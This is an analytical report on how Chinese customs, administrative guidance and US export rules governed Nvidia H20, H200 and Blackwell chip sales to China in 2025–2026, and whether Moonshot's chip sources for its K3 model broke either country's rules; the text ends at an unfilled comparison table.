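Customs officers can keep a chip out of China whether or not the buyer cooperates. In January 2026 they told customs agents, the firms that handle clearance for importers, that the H200 could not enter. Reuters' sources, in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, did not know whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure, and the authorities had given no reasons. Officials also told technology companies that week not to buy H200s unless necessary. Such guidance discourages orders, and customs can stop the delivery of any chips that companies order anyway.

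The evidence of a formal customs order is slightly better for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China and that some buyers used for AI. The Financial Times saw a document confirming that customs had added the card to a list of banned goods on 15 May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports* describes the same event as an end to import permits and notes that customs had published no formal notice. The list might reflect one of the temporary bans that the Foreign Trade Law allows, but nobody has reported that the State Council approved one. Global Trade Alert's *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) again lists the measure as "Instrument unclear".

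Beijing can also allow some imports selectively. When it eased the H200 restrictions in July 2026, it told selected companies they could buy limited numbers if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that they also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. This works much like the licensing of restricted goods under the Foreign Trade Law, but that law requires agencies to distribute quotas openly and fairly, and the government has published no criteria for the H200. *Ask Huawei First, Close the Gate Later* identifies the NDRC, China's main planning agency, as the body that reviews each purchase.

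The roles of the NDRC and the industry ministry, MIIT, in the 2025 guidance are less certain. Reuters' August story named the CAC and referred to "other agencies". In January 2026 Reuters asked customs, MIIT and the NDRC for comment on the H200 instructions. This suggests that Reuters thought they were involved, but does not establish which of them gave the orders.

### The inquiries into Nvidia

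The security and antitrust inquiries are the most public of China's measures but the least direct, because they place demands on Nvidia and leave its customers free to buy. The CAC required Nvidia to explain itself and submit supporting material, but its notice did not prohibit the H20. TrendForce's *Beijing Says NVIDIA Violated Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025) reports that SAMR's September announcement was a single sentence and puts the possible fine at up to 10 percent of Nvidia's sales in China. *Ask Huawei First, Close the Gate Later* reports that SAMR had announced no penalty as of August 2026.

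An unfinished case may be more useful to Beijing than a fine. The government can drop or pursue it in negotiations, and the open case warns Chinese customers that relying on Nvidia carries a political risk. But the two inquiries have little bearing on the Moonshot case, because nothing in either announcement would make it illegal for a Chinese company to import, rent or use a Blackwell chip.

### The legal force of administrative guidance

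Most of the reported restrictions on buyers are administrative guidance, which in Chinese law is supposed to be voluntary. The Guangzhou Administration for Industry and Commerce's rules, *广州市工商行政管理机关行政指导工作暂行规则*, define it as the use of non-coercive methods, such as suggestions, reminders, warnings and summonses to a talk, to lead a firm to do something or refrain from it voluntarily. Officials can give simple guidance orally, by telephone or by text message. These rules cover one kind of regulator in one city and do not bind the CAC, but they illustrate what the term ordinarily means.

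A firm can't challenge guidance in an administrative lawsuit, because guidance is supposed to be voluntary. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院关于适用《中华人民共和国行政诉讼法》的解释* (2018) lists it among the official acts that courts can't review, along with mediation and agencies' internal preparations.

An instruction to cancel existing orders doesn't look voluntary, and a firm might argue in court that it is really a binding order and so open to challenge. The firm would first have to prove what officials had told it, perhaps in a meeting that produced no document. It would also be suing a regulator whose goodwill it needs. The CAC oversees online content and data security and runs the registration system for chatbots offered to the Chinese public, so a company like ByteDance or Moonshot has much more to lose from a bad relationship with the CAC than from a cancelled chip order. That probably explains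 why firms comply even though none of the reports mentions a penalty for refusing.

A company can therefore defy official guidance without breaking a law. If the CAC told a firm not to buy H20s and the firm bought them anyway, customs would need some further basis to penalise it, such as a listed ban, a missing licence or a false declaration. If customs refused particular goods at the border, the importer could in principle appeal that decision, but would have little to appeal against without a written reason.

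### Whether any Chinese rule names Blackwell

No published Chinese rule is known to name Blackwell. Beijing had little need for a rule against the chips that Moonshot is said to have used, because the US ban left no legal trade in them for Chinese officials to stop. There was a legal trade in the H20 and later the H200.

Chinese rules may even have allowed such imports. *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels* (Lee and Li) reported in July 2025, when dealers in China were openly advertising B200 servers, that Chinese regulations let the servers in legally if they cleared customs and taxes were paid. The article, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, cites no regulation and appeared before the CAC summoned Nvidia. But its claim is consistent with the Foreign Trade Law, which allows the import of anything not banned or restricted.

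The products that Beijing blocked include two that use Blackwell technology, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card. Asia Times reported that the gaming card had been cleared for sale in China in August 2025, nine months before customs stopped it. Nvidia had weakened both products to satisfy US rules, so it could sell them in China until Chinese officials intervened. China's known restrictions on Blackwell therefore cover the versions that Washington allowed, which supports the idea that the US ban on the stronger chips made a Chinese ban unnecessary.

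An unpublished instruction could still cover B300s. If The Information was right that the CAC told three companies to stop buying Nvidia chips altogether, those companies could not have bought B300s without defying the CAC. In May 2026, The Next Web described a general directive to China's largest AI companies to stop acquiring Nvidia processors, though its examples were the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Tom's Hardware was probably referring to this general pressure when it wrote that Chinese policies "block" Blackwell imports. Guidance to large companies not to buy is weaker than an import ban, and it might not apply to a small trading firm that buys servers and rents them out.

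### Whether China blocks the H20

Tom's Hardware was literally correct that Chinese trade law does not block the H20, since nobody has found a published law that bans the chip. But that claim leaves out official pressure, which seems to be the basis for its claim about Blackwell.

Reuters, in a story carried by The Standard, reported that Beijing had "de facto blocked" new sales from around August 2025, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. Bloomberg's sources described guidance against using the H20 as well as buying it, but the guidance was strongest for government and security work, and nobody reported an order to switch off existing machines. Chinese technology companies had stockpiled over 1.3 million H20s in the first half of 2025, according to *Ask Huawei First, Close the Gate Later*. Moonshot could therefore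 be serving K3's users on H20s that entered China before the guidance, which would be consistent with Beijing's later pressure on buyers.

### Why officials leave instructions unpublished

Unpublished instructions are easier to adjust from month to month than a published catalogue. Officials can treat each chip and each company differently, and change their minds without repealing anything. This suits a policy that depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve. *Ask Huawei First, Close the Gate Later* cites a Financial Times report from September 2025 that regulators had asked domestic chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's China models before acting against those models.

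Because these restrictions have no published text, the Foreign Ministry can also deny them and describe a fall in purchases as the companies' own choice. A published ban might invite a complaint at the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally forbid import bans, and it would undercut Beijing's criticism of US controls. Nvidia also has a harder time lobbying without a text it can ask officials to amend.

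Bargaining is another possible motive. The H20 summons came days after US-Chinese trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). SAMR announced its antitrust finding during another week of talks (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*), and customs stopped the RTX 5090D V2 during Trump's visit to Beijing. The timing suggests a link, but the two countries negotiated so often in this period that some of these actions would have coincided with talks anyway.

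No official has explained the secrecy, so these motives are all inferred from what secrecy allows Beijing to do. Indecision could also explain it, because agencies that have not agreed on a policy may prefer to give temporary instructions by telephone. In January 2026 Reuters could not determine whether Beijing wanted to ban the H200, was still considering restrictions or was seeking leverage.

This uncertainty makes it hard for both Chinese buyers and Nvidia to plan. Tencent told investors on 13 August 2025 that it was waiting for more clarity before buying H20s, according to Trivium China's *Tencent pauses H20 buys amid CAC scrutiny* (2025). Firms that had begun testing the RTX Pro 6000D had to stop. A company that cancels an order because of an oral instruction may have no document to show its supplier, and a developer that installs foreign chips can't be sure that regulators will let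 it keep them. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in May 2026 that the company did not know whether China would allow any H200 imports, and Nvidia left those sales out of its forecast.

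## How China approved and withheld the Nvidia H200 in 2026

Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200 by May 2026, which left Beijing as the main obstacle. In November most of the H200s intended for China were reportedly still outside the mainland. The US side of this account is based on published rules and public statements, but the Chinese side comes almost entirely from unnamed sources.

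### The steps in a purchase

The contract manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 for Nvidia in Taiwan. Until 15 January 2026, US officials presumed they would refuse any licence to send one to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. "Total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value, must be under 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), while a B300 scores at least 36,000. Memory speed must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the H200 reaches 4,800.

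The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay US customers' orders, and that it will ship no more than half as many of the same chips to China as to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must give the US government a list of those with Chinese headquarters. Before export, an independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment on US soil.

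Because of the laboratory test, the chips must travel from Taiwan to China through the United States. They can't go directly because US officials still refuse exports from other countries by default, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026). When the chips enter the United States, they incur a 25 percent tariff that President Trump imposed on 14 January. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers certain chips not intended for use in the country. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) adds that importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the goods. The tariff gives the US Treasury the 25 percent share of H200 sales that Trump had asked for in December.

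The Chinese buyer also has to justify the quantity and purpose of its order to its own government. Officials were willing to allow H200 imports for training but wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The NDRC then decides on each purchase. It has no known deadline, so officials can delay an order without refusing it.

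Customs clearance is the last step. Hong Kong has its own customs system, so chips can land there without passing mainland customs. But US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* notes. An H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse therefore counts as having reached China under its US licence, but not as imported under Beijing's restrictions.

### From the US easing to the first deliveries

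In January 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the agency's announcement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That same month, Chinese customs officers were telling agents that the chip could not enter China.

By May, Washington had cleared about ten firms to buy the H200, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Financial Times put the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. If every firm had the full amount, the licences would cover about a million H200s. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from the licences.

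Beijing signalled a change on 8 July, when The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would get permission to buy some H200s. Officials had not settled the total, but two unnamed people thought it might be less than 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this would be under half of what the companies had asked for, which implies requests for more than 400,000. By comparison, a single data centre can hold more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times.

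Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported that Kessler told a committee of the House of Representatives on 14 July that the number of chips shipped under US licences was "trivial". Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that the number of licence holders was growing but deliveries were negligible.

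The first sizeable deliveries came in August. Two people told the Financial Times that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). A few other firms were expected to get similar amounts. Ten thousand chips are a tenth of each firm's US allowance, but they could pretrain a model like K3 in about two months, on the assumptions used earlier for the Alibaba cluster.

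Nvidia confirmed the first shipments later that month, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. But Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China in its forecast for the next quarter. The company evidently did not see two deliveries as a sign that Beijing would keep approving more.

### The condition that chips stay outside the mainland

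According to the Financial Times, Beijing let companies buy H200s but wanted them to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland, and regulators told them that they could ship to Hong Kong. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) also describes the condition as applying to most of each firm's allowance.

This arrangement would let a company like Tencent use more Nvidia chips over a network while mainland data centres still had to fill up with Chinese ones. But under the US rule, exports to Chinese companies' facilities in third countries still face a presumption of refusal, so a Chinese firm could not count on sending its H200s to a data centre in Malaysia. That leaves few possible locations, and Hong Kong is the obvious one that suits both governments.

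Hong Kong is also a poor place to run so many chips. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, the city "can't power them". An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need about 750 megawatts before cooling, compared with the city's peak demand of around 10,000 megawatts. A buyer that accepted Beijing's condition might therefore be unable to run the chips it bought.

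### The stockpile in Hong Kong

On 6 November Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some chips in over the preceding months, and one person said several major internet companies had each received about 10,000. That matches the Financial Times's August report, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same people. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also moved through intermediaries and indirect routes.

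The NDRC and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters, and neither did Nvidia. No official has confirmed that the stockpile exists.

US licences would allow exports of 600,000 chips if ten firms really could buy 100,000 each. The rule's 50 percent limit would also require American customers to have taken at least 1.2 million H200s. The 600,000 figure is much harder to reconcile with Beijing's reported plans, because it is three times the total Chinese officials were reportedly considering in July. Whoever sent the chips to Hong Kong was either betting that Beijing would relent or expecting to use them in Hong Kong.

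Reuters also differs from the Financial Times in describing the chips as "awaiting shipment", since the Financial Times reported that Beijing wanted the hardware to stay outside China. The owners may have hoped to move chips that officials had told them to leave where they were.

### How many H200s Nvidia's revenue would buy

Nvidia gave the only official sales figure on 17 November. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang resigned the week before, told analysts that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. This was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter.

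Nvidia has not disclosed what it charges for a licensed H200, so the number of chips has to be estimated. The closest reported price is for complete servers on the unofficial market. One person told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. At roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $112,000 per chip, up from $37,000, including a share of the rest of the server. The older price is the better guide because the recent one reflects scarcity inside China. Subtracting an allowance for the rest of the server leaves perhaps $30,000 per chip.

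| Assumed price per H200 | Basis | Chips for $2.4 billion | Share of 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | Year-earlier server price, less an allowance for other parts | 80,000 | 13% |
| $37,000 | Year-earlier server price divided by eight | 65,000 | 11% |
| $112,000 | October 2026 server price divided by eight | 21,000 | 4% |

The revenue therefore fits the reported deliveries far better than the stockpile. If six to eight companies received 10,000 chips each, those sales would account for nearly all of the $2.4 billion at the two lower prices. Selling 600,000 H200s at $30,000 each would have brought in $18 billion, and they would have had to sell for $4,000 each to bring in only $2.4 billion. Nvidia may have sold fewer H200s than the table suggests, because Kress's figure covers all licensed Hopper products and may include some H20s.

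Timing explains little of the gap. H200 sales to China had produced no revenue by May, and in mid-July Kessler called shipments trivial, so few of the chips can have been sold in earlier quarters. Nvidia could have sold more after 25 October, but it is very unlikely to have sold half a million in the twelve days before Reuters published its story.

A likelier explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company books revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, so unsold stock adds nothing to sales. In August Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. If it later moved most of these to Hong Kong, the two reports would describe roughly the same chips. The US tariff is a reason to doubt this, because Nvidia would have been taking a large risk on chips it had not sold. At $30,000 a chip, the duty on 600,000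 H200s could come to $4.5 billion, and the importer would not get it back if Beijing never let the chips in.

Some of the stockpile might also have reached Hong Kong without a US licence, in which case Kress's figure would not include it. Or the figure of 600,000 could be wrong. Two people might have counted chips that companies had reserved as well as chips in storage.

### Nvidia's halt

Kress also told analysts that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that she gave no reason and did not make clear whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), carrying Bloomberg's account, reports the same statement and notes that Nvidia's forecast includes no such sales. The forecast alone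 is weak evidence of a halt, because the August forecast also assumed no sales to China and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion there. Nobody had reported a resumption by early December.

Beijing's restrictions alone could explain the halt, since hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong and Nvidia had little reason to send more. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had been refusing most deliveries, but treats the halt as Nvidia's own choice under pressure from Washington. The US government had issued its rules on Chinese companies' remote access to chips the day before Kress spoke. Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy and export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* links the heightened scrutiny of the company's China sales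 to revelations about Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

Both pressures probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. For most of the year, Washington's permission and Beijing's refusal had explained the whole situation. From November, Nvidia's halt was an obstacle too.

More H200s could still enter the mainland. If Chinese companies own some of the chips in Hong Kong, the NDRC could approve those imports without Nvidia shipping anything. Any chips there that Nvidia owns may go to customers elsewhere.

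### Whether Moonshot was a permitted buyer

Reports do not name Moonshot among the buyers approved by Washington or Beijing. Those on the US licences name Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com, and those on Beijing's permissions name Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. But neither government has published a list. The reports name only four of the roughly ten firms that Washington had cleared by May, and The Information gave the three firms with Beijing's permission as examples. Moonshot's absence is therefore weak evidence that it lacked permission.

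Moonshot could also have used approved H200s without buying them, through the cloud businesses of its investors Alibaba and Tencent. The US rule would then have required the list of remote users submitted with the licence application to include Moonshot. Those lists are not public either.

Moonshot released K3 two days after Kessler described shipments as trivial and weeks before the August deliveries. If the 20,000 chips in the Alibaba cluster were H200s, they can't have come from those deliveries, and a shipment of that size is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony. They would have had to be outside China or to have entered by some other route. Or Alibaba may have been telling the truth when it denied that they were H200s. In any of these cases, the 2026 approvals came too late to explain how Moonshot trained K3, though they may have helped Moonshot or its suppliers afterwards.

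### Three million RTX Pro 5500 cards

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a new workstation card weak enough to satisfy US export rules. The cards cost about $11,400 each, bringing the orders to over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). That is more than fourteen times Nvidia's revenue from licensed Hopper chips in the quarter. Chinese customers ordered more than six million cards in total.

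The immediate obstacle to these orders is production. One source told Reuters that Nvidia could make no more than three million cards worldwide in 2027, and another said partners might receive only 5 to 10 percent of their requests. By 4 November the estimate had fallen to 1 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which would be about 60,000 cards on orders for six million. Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia blamed "outdated" export curbs for the rush.

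Orders on this scale probably exaggerate what the companies need, because a customer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a reason to request ten times what it needs. Still, demand has clearly changed since 2025. According to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), the new card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese firms had considered too expensive for its performance. Nvidia has since discontinued the older card, whose price in China has doubled.

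Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to admit the RTX Pro 5500. Kwon reports that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial shipments in the first quarter of 2027. None of these reports mentions Chinese permission to import the card, and the precedent is discouraging, since in September 2025 the CAC told companies to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. The card's intended use may also count against it, because Chinese companies want it mainly for inference, which officials reserved as far as possible for Chinese processors when they agreed to admit some H200s.

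## Whether Moonshot's sources of chips broke Chinese or US rules

No public evidence shows that Moonshot broke a Chinese import rule. Customs law applies mainly to whoever brings goods across the border, and no report identifies Moonshot as an importer of Blackwell chips. US law is a bigger risk for the company. The US ban on supplying Blackwells to Chinese firms applies mainly to sellers, but it can also apply to a customer that knowingly uses illegally exported chips, even if it only rents them.

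### What counts as smuggling in China

China's Customs Law defines smuggling as evading customs supervision to avoid tax or an import ban or restriction. Smugglers often do this by making a false declaration, such as describing an AI server as an ordinary computer or understating its price. Smuggling requires intent, so an honest mistake on the declaration normally leads to a fine at most.

China's Criminal Law treats evading import tax and evading import controls as separate offences. Article 153 covers unpaid tax on ordinary goods. Under a 2014 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecution office, a company commits this offence once it evades 200,000 yuan in tax. Article 151 covers prohibited goods, and an importer can be guilty under it even if it paid all the tax. The 2014 interpretation also applies Article 151 to restricted goods imported without a permit.

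People in China can be convicted for evading import duties on legal goods. A guide to Chinese customs practice from the legal directory Chambers describes a man named Jiang who used other people's duty-free allowances in Hainan to buy goods for resale in Shenzhen and elsewhere. A court found him guilty after he evaded about 447,000 yuan in import duties.

AI servers easily reach the tax threshold. China charges no ordinary tariff on servers, but importers owe 13 percent value-added tax. Lee and Li put the price of an eight-chip B200 server in China at 3 million yuan or more in mid-2025. Even if customs valued one at 2 million yuan, hiding it would evade 260,000 yuan in tax, enough to count as a crime for a company. Hiding twenty would evade more than 5 million yuan, and the managers responsible would face at least ten years in prison. Still, a legitimate company saves little by hiding a server,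 since it can usually deduct the tax it pays at the border from the tax it charges its customers. A trader who hides one probably fears that customs will refuse it.

The offence of importing prohibited goods is harder to apply to Nvidia's chips, because no published catalogue is known to list them. A prosecutor would have to rely on an unpublished order and show that the importer knew of it. Chinese lawyers have written more about illegal exports, where a court can look up the goods in a catalogue from the commerce ministry and customs. Chen Yu and colleagues (2025), of the law firm Han Kun, discuss an export case in which a Shenzhen court sentenced the ringleader of a 27-person group to twelve years for smuggling antimony ingots.

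### Whether paying the tax was enough

In July 2025, it was apparently legal to receive and sell restricted Nvidia chips in China as long as somebody had paid the border tariffs. OODA Loop's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1bn smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which reproduces part of a Financial Times investigation, attributes this view to unnamed lawyers. Lee and Li's similar statement draws on the same investigation, so the two reports amount to one source. But the lawyers' view fits earlier customs practice. The Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* reports that customs had previously done little to stop chip imports if the importer paid the duties.

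In autumn 2025, Chinese customs began checking for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. One person told the Financial Times that officers later extended the checks to all advanced semiconductor products, partly to catch high-end chips exported in breach of US controls.

Breaking a US export rule is not in itself an offence in China, so officers who found a Blackwell server needed another ground to act against the importer. Fudzilla, summarising the Financial Times, reported that some officers were checking whether companies had previously made false declarations for high-end chips. A false declaration would give officers a ground to act even if China had not banned the chip.

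In 2026, Chinese customs refused the H200 and the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card, so importers could no longer bring those chips into China just by paying tax. Nobody has reported a similar order for the B200, B300 or GB300.

A Blackwell server was probably legal in China if its importer declared it and paid tax on it in July 2025. Customs officers might well have stopped the same server in 2026, though it is unclear what law they would have cited. An importer who expects a refusal has a reason to mislabel the goods, and mislabelling them to get past a restriction can turn an import of doubtful legality into smuggling.

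### Blackwell servers bought by Moonshot

If Moonshot bought Blackwell servers and had them shipped to China in its own name, it was the importer and had to declare them accurately and pay the tax. No published evidence shows that it imported any or made a false declaration.

Moonshot could instead have bought servers from a trader who already had them in China. The trader, or someone further up the chain, would then be the importer. The buyer could still be liable, because Article 155 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who knowingly buys a large enough quantity of smuggled goods directly from the smuggler. A company that bought through several dealers would be harder to prosecute under that article, although a more general offence of handling the proceeds of crime could apply if it knew the servers had been smuggled.

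The GB300 servers in Kratsios's accusation may have been in Thailand. If Moonshot bought and kept them there, no Chinese import rule applied. China also controls the movement of capital by making companies register some investments abroad, but no report suggests that Moonshot broke those rules.

### Blackwell servers rented inside China

The Information's account of K3's training and the disputed Qingyang documents both seem to describe rented machines. If the servers were on the mainland, Moonshot's suppliers or the dealers they bought from imported them, and those companies, not Moonshot, had to declare the servers and pay the tax.

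Article 155 refers to purchases and does not mention leases, so renting a smuggled server is legally different from buying one. A company that rents one could still be an accomplice under Article 156, which covers people who conspire with smugglers and provide money, storage, transport or other help. This might include a developer that ordered servers and paid in advance, knowing the supplier would smuggle them. It would not include a developer that rented time on machines already running in a data centre, even if it suspected they had arrived illegally.

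It therefore matters whether Moonshot agreed to rent the Qingyang servers before or after they entered China. If Lingmeixin did pledge a rental contract with Moonshot to get its loan, Moonshot's promise to pay rent helped finance the purchase. But the seller was another Chinese company and may already have had the servers in China, in which case the lease played no part in importing them. No report alleges that anyone mislabelled these servers or failed to pay tax on them.

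Customs may confiscate smuggled goods, so a company that rents smuggled chips can lose access to them without having committed an offence. Moonshot could lose a cluster in the middle of a training run because of something its supplier's supplier had done.

The unpublished instructions to chip buyers and data centre developers don't clearly cover rental either. No report describes an order telling AI developers not to rent Nvidia chips. The two firms that supplied Moonshot with Blackwells may have ignored official guidance, depending on who they are and what officials told them, but Moonshot did not necessarily do so.

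### Chips used abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips in another country, customs has no hardware to inspect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into one such deal, involving the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 GB200 racks, containing 2,304 Blackwell chips, for about $100 million after its supplier had found INF Tech as a customer. The racks were at Indosat's Jakarta site by October 2025 and stayed there while INF Tech used them over a network. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal.

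In such a deal, the developer sends training data and software out of China and brings the finished model back. Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AI 管制前沿*, also from Han Kun, warn Chinese companies that these transfers can fall under two sets of Chinese rules.

One is data law, which requires companies to pass a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad. Under rules that the CAC issued in March 2024, a company has to treat data as important only if the authorities have told it to or have published a list that includes the data. A company also needs an assessment if, in a year, it sends abroad personal information on more than a million people or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. Public web text, which makes up much of the pretraining data, may need no assessment, though it can contain personal details. Conversations between Kimi and its users would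 be riskier to send to Thailand.

The other set of rules restricts technology exports. Duan and colleagues write that a company may need permission to send an algorithm to a foreign computing platform, or to export the trained model, if the technology is on China's list of restricted exports. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for K3 itself, because Moonshot published the model's parameters worldwide and nobody has reported an objection from Chinese officials. Officials could treat Moonshot's unpublished training software differently.

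No report accuses Moonshot of breaking the data or technology rules, and neither set of rules is meant to stop Chinese developers from using Nvidia chips. Beijing appears comfortable with its companies using such chips outside the mainland, since it reportedly wanted them to keep most of their licensed H200s there.

### Hopper chips from Alibaba

Whether the Alibaba cluster was legal depends on which chips it used, where they were and when they arrived, none of which Alibaba has disclosed. If they were H20s that Alibaba imported before the US licence requirement of April 2025, the cluster was probably legal under both US and Chinese rules. The older H800 could also be imported legally until late 2023.

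A cluster of 20,000 H200s on the mainland would almost certainly have broken US rules, because so few had been shipped under US licences when Moonshot released K3. It need not have broken Chinese rules, because Alibaba or a dealer could have declared the chips and paid the tax before customs tightened its checks. But an importer between January and July 2026 would have had to get around an order that customs had given to its agents.

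If Alibaba bought the chips after the CAC reportedly told it to stop, it defied official guidance, though not necessarily the law. Moonshot was Alibaba's cloud customer, and there is no sign that the instruction applied to customers. If the cluster was abroad, the chips were not imported into China.

### US rules on buying and renting

The United States requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company plans to use them. Duan and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that this applied even if the chips were sent through another country. The May 2026 memo on sales to Chinese companies seems to have restated this position. If Moonshot bought GB300s in Thailand without a licence, the sale broke US rules even if the servers never left Thailand.

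US law also reaches further down the supply chain than Chinese smuggling law. A provision called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store or finance goods covered by the export rules if they know a violation has occurred. Duan and colleagues warn that US officials interpret "knowing" very broadly. A Chinese developer that rents illegally exported Blackwells may therefore break US law by using them, though the US government would struggle to enforce a penalty inside China. So far prosecutors have pursued suppliers. In August 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of two Chinese nationals accused of shipping AI chips to China through a company, ALX Solutions.

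While Moonshot was building K3, US rules did not treat providing computing power over a network as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided this in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) by the law firm Wiley. A Thai data centre could therefore legally rent GB300s to Moonshot if it had obtained them legally. There was an exception if the supplier knew that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but nobody has publicly made that accusation about K3. Tom's Hardware used the word "circumvented" in its headline, but the article called rental "apparently fair game".

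Washington narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts selling that much computing power to Chinese companies. Officials consider each application on its merits. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. It also adds a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies.

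Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is about 760 H200s or, at most, 330 B300s. On the assumptions used earlier for the Qingyang servers, training K3 in three months would take enough Blackwells to exceed the threshold roughly nine times over. A developer can't avoid the threshold just by spreading its work across several sites, because the rule counts data centres linked into a single system together. Moonshot's engineers reportedly built such a system for K3.

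The main delayed provision covers data centres that were already selling significant computing power to Chinese companies. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The restrictions would affect their future supply of chips, and the provision sets no penalty for their Chinese customers. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and the agency may still revise it.

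The rule came four months after K3, so it does not make Moonshot's earlier rental illegal. But according to Morrison Foerster, the agency makes "contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese companies remotely. If officials acted on those assertions, a data centre or its suppliers might have to defend a deal they had thought was lawful.

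The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access itself, whereas the November rule still regulates the supply of hardware and changes in its use. The House of Representatives had passed the bill by mid-November, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

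### The arrangements compared

The table shows how the rules in force while Moonshot was building K3 would apply to each arrangement if it took place. Several of the arrangements remain unproven.

| Arrangement | Who brought hardware into China | Chinese rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
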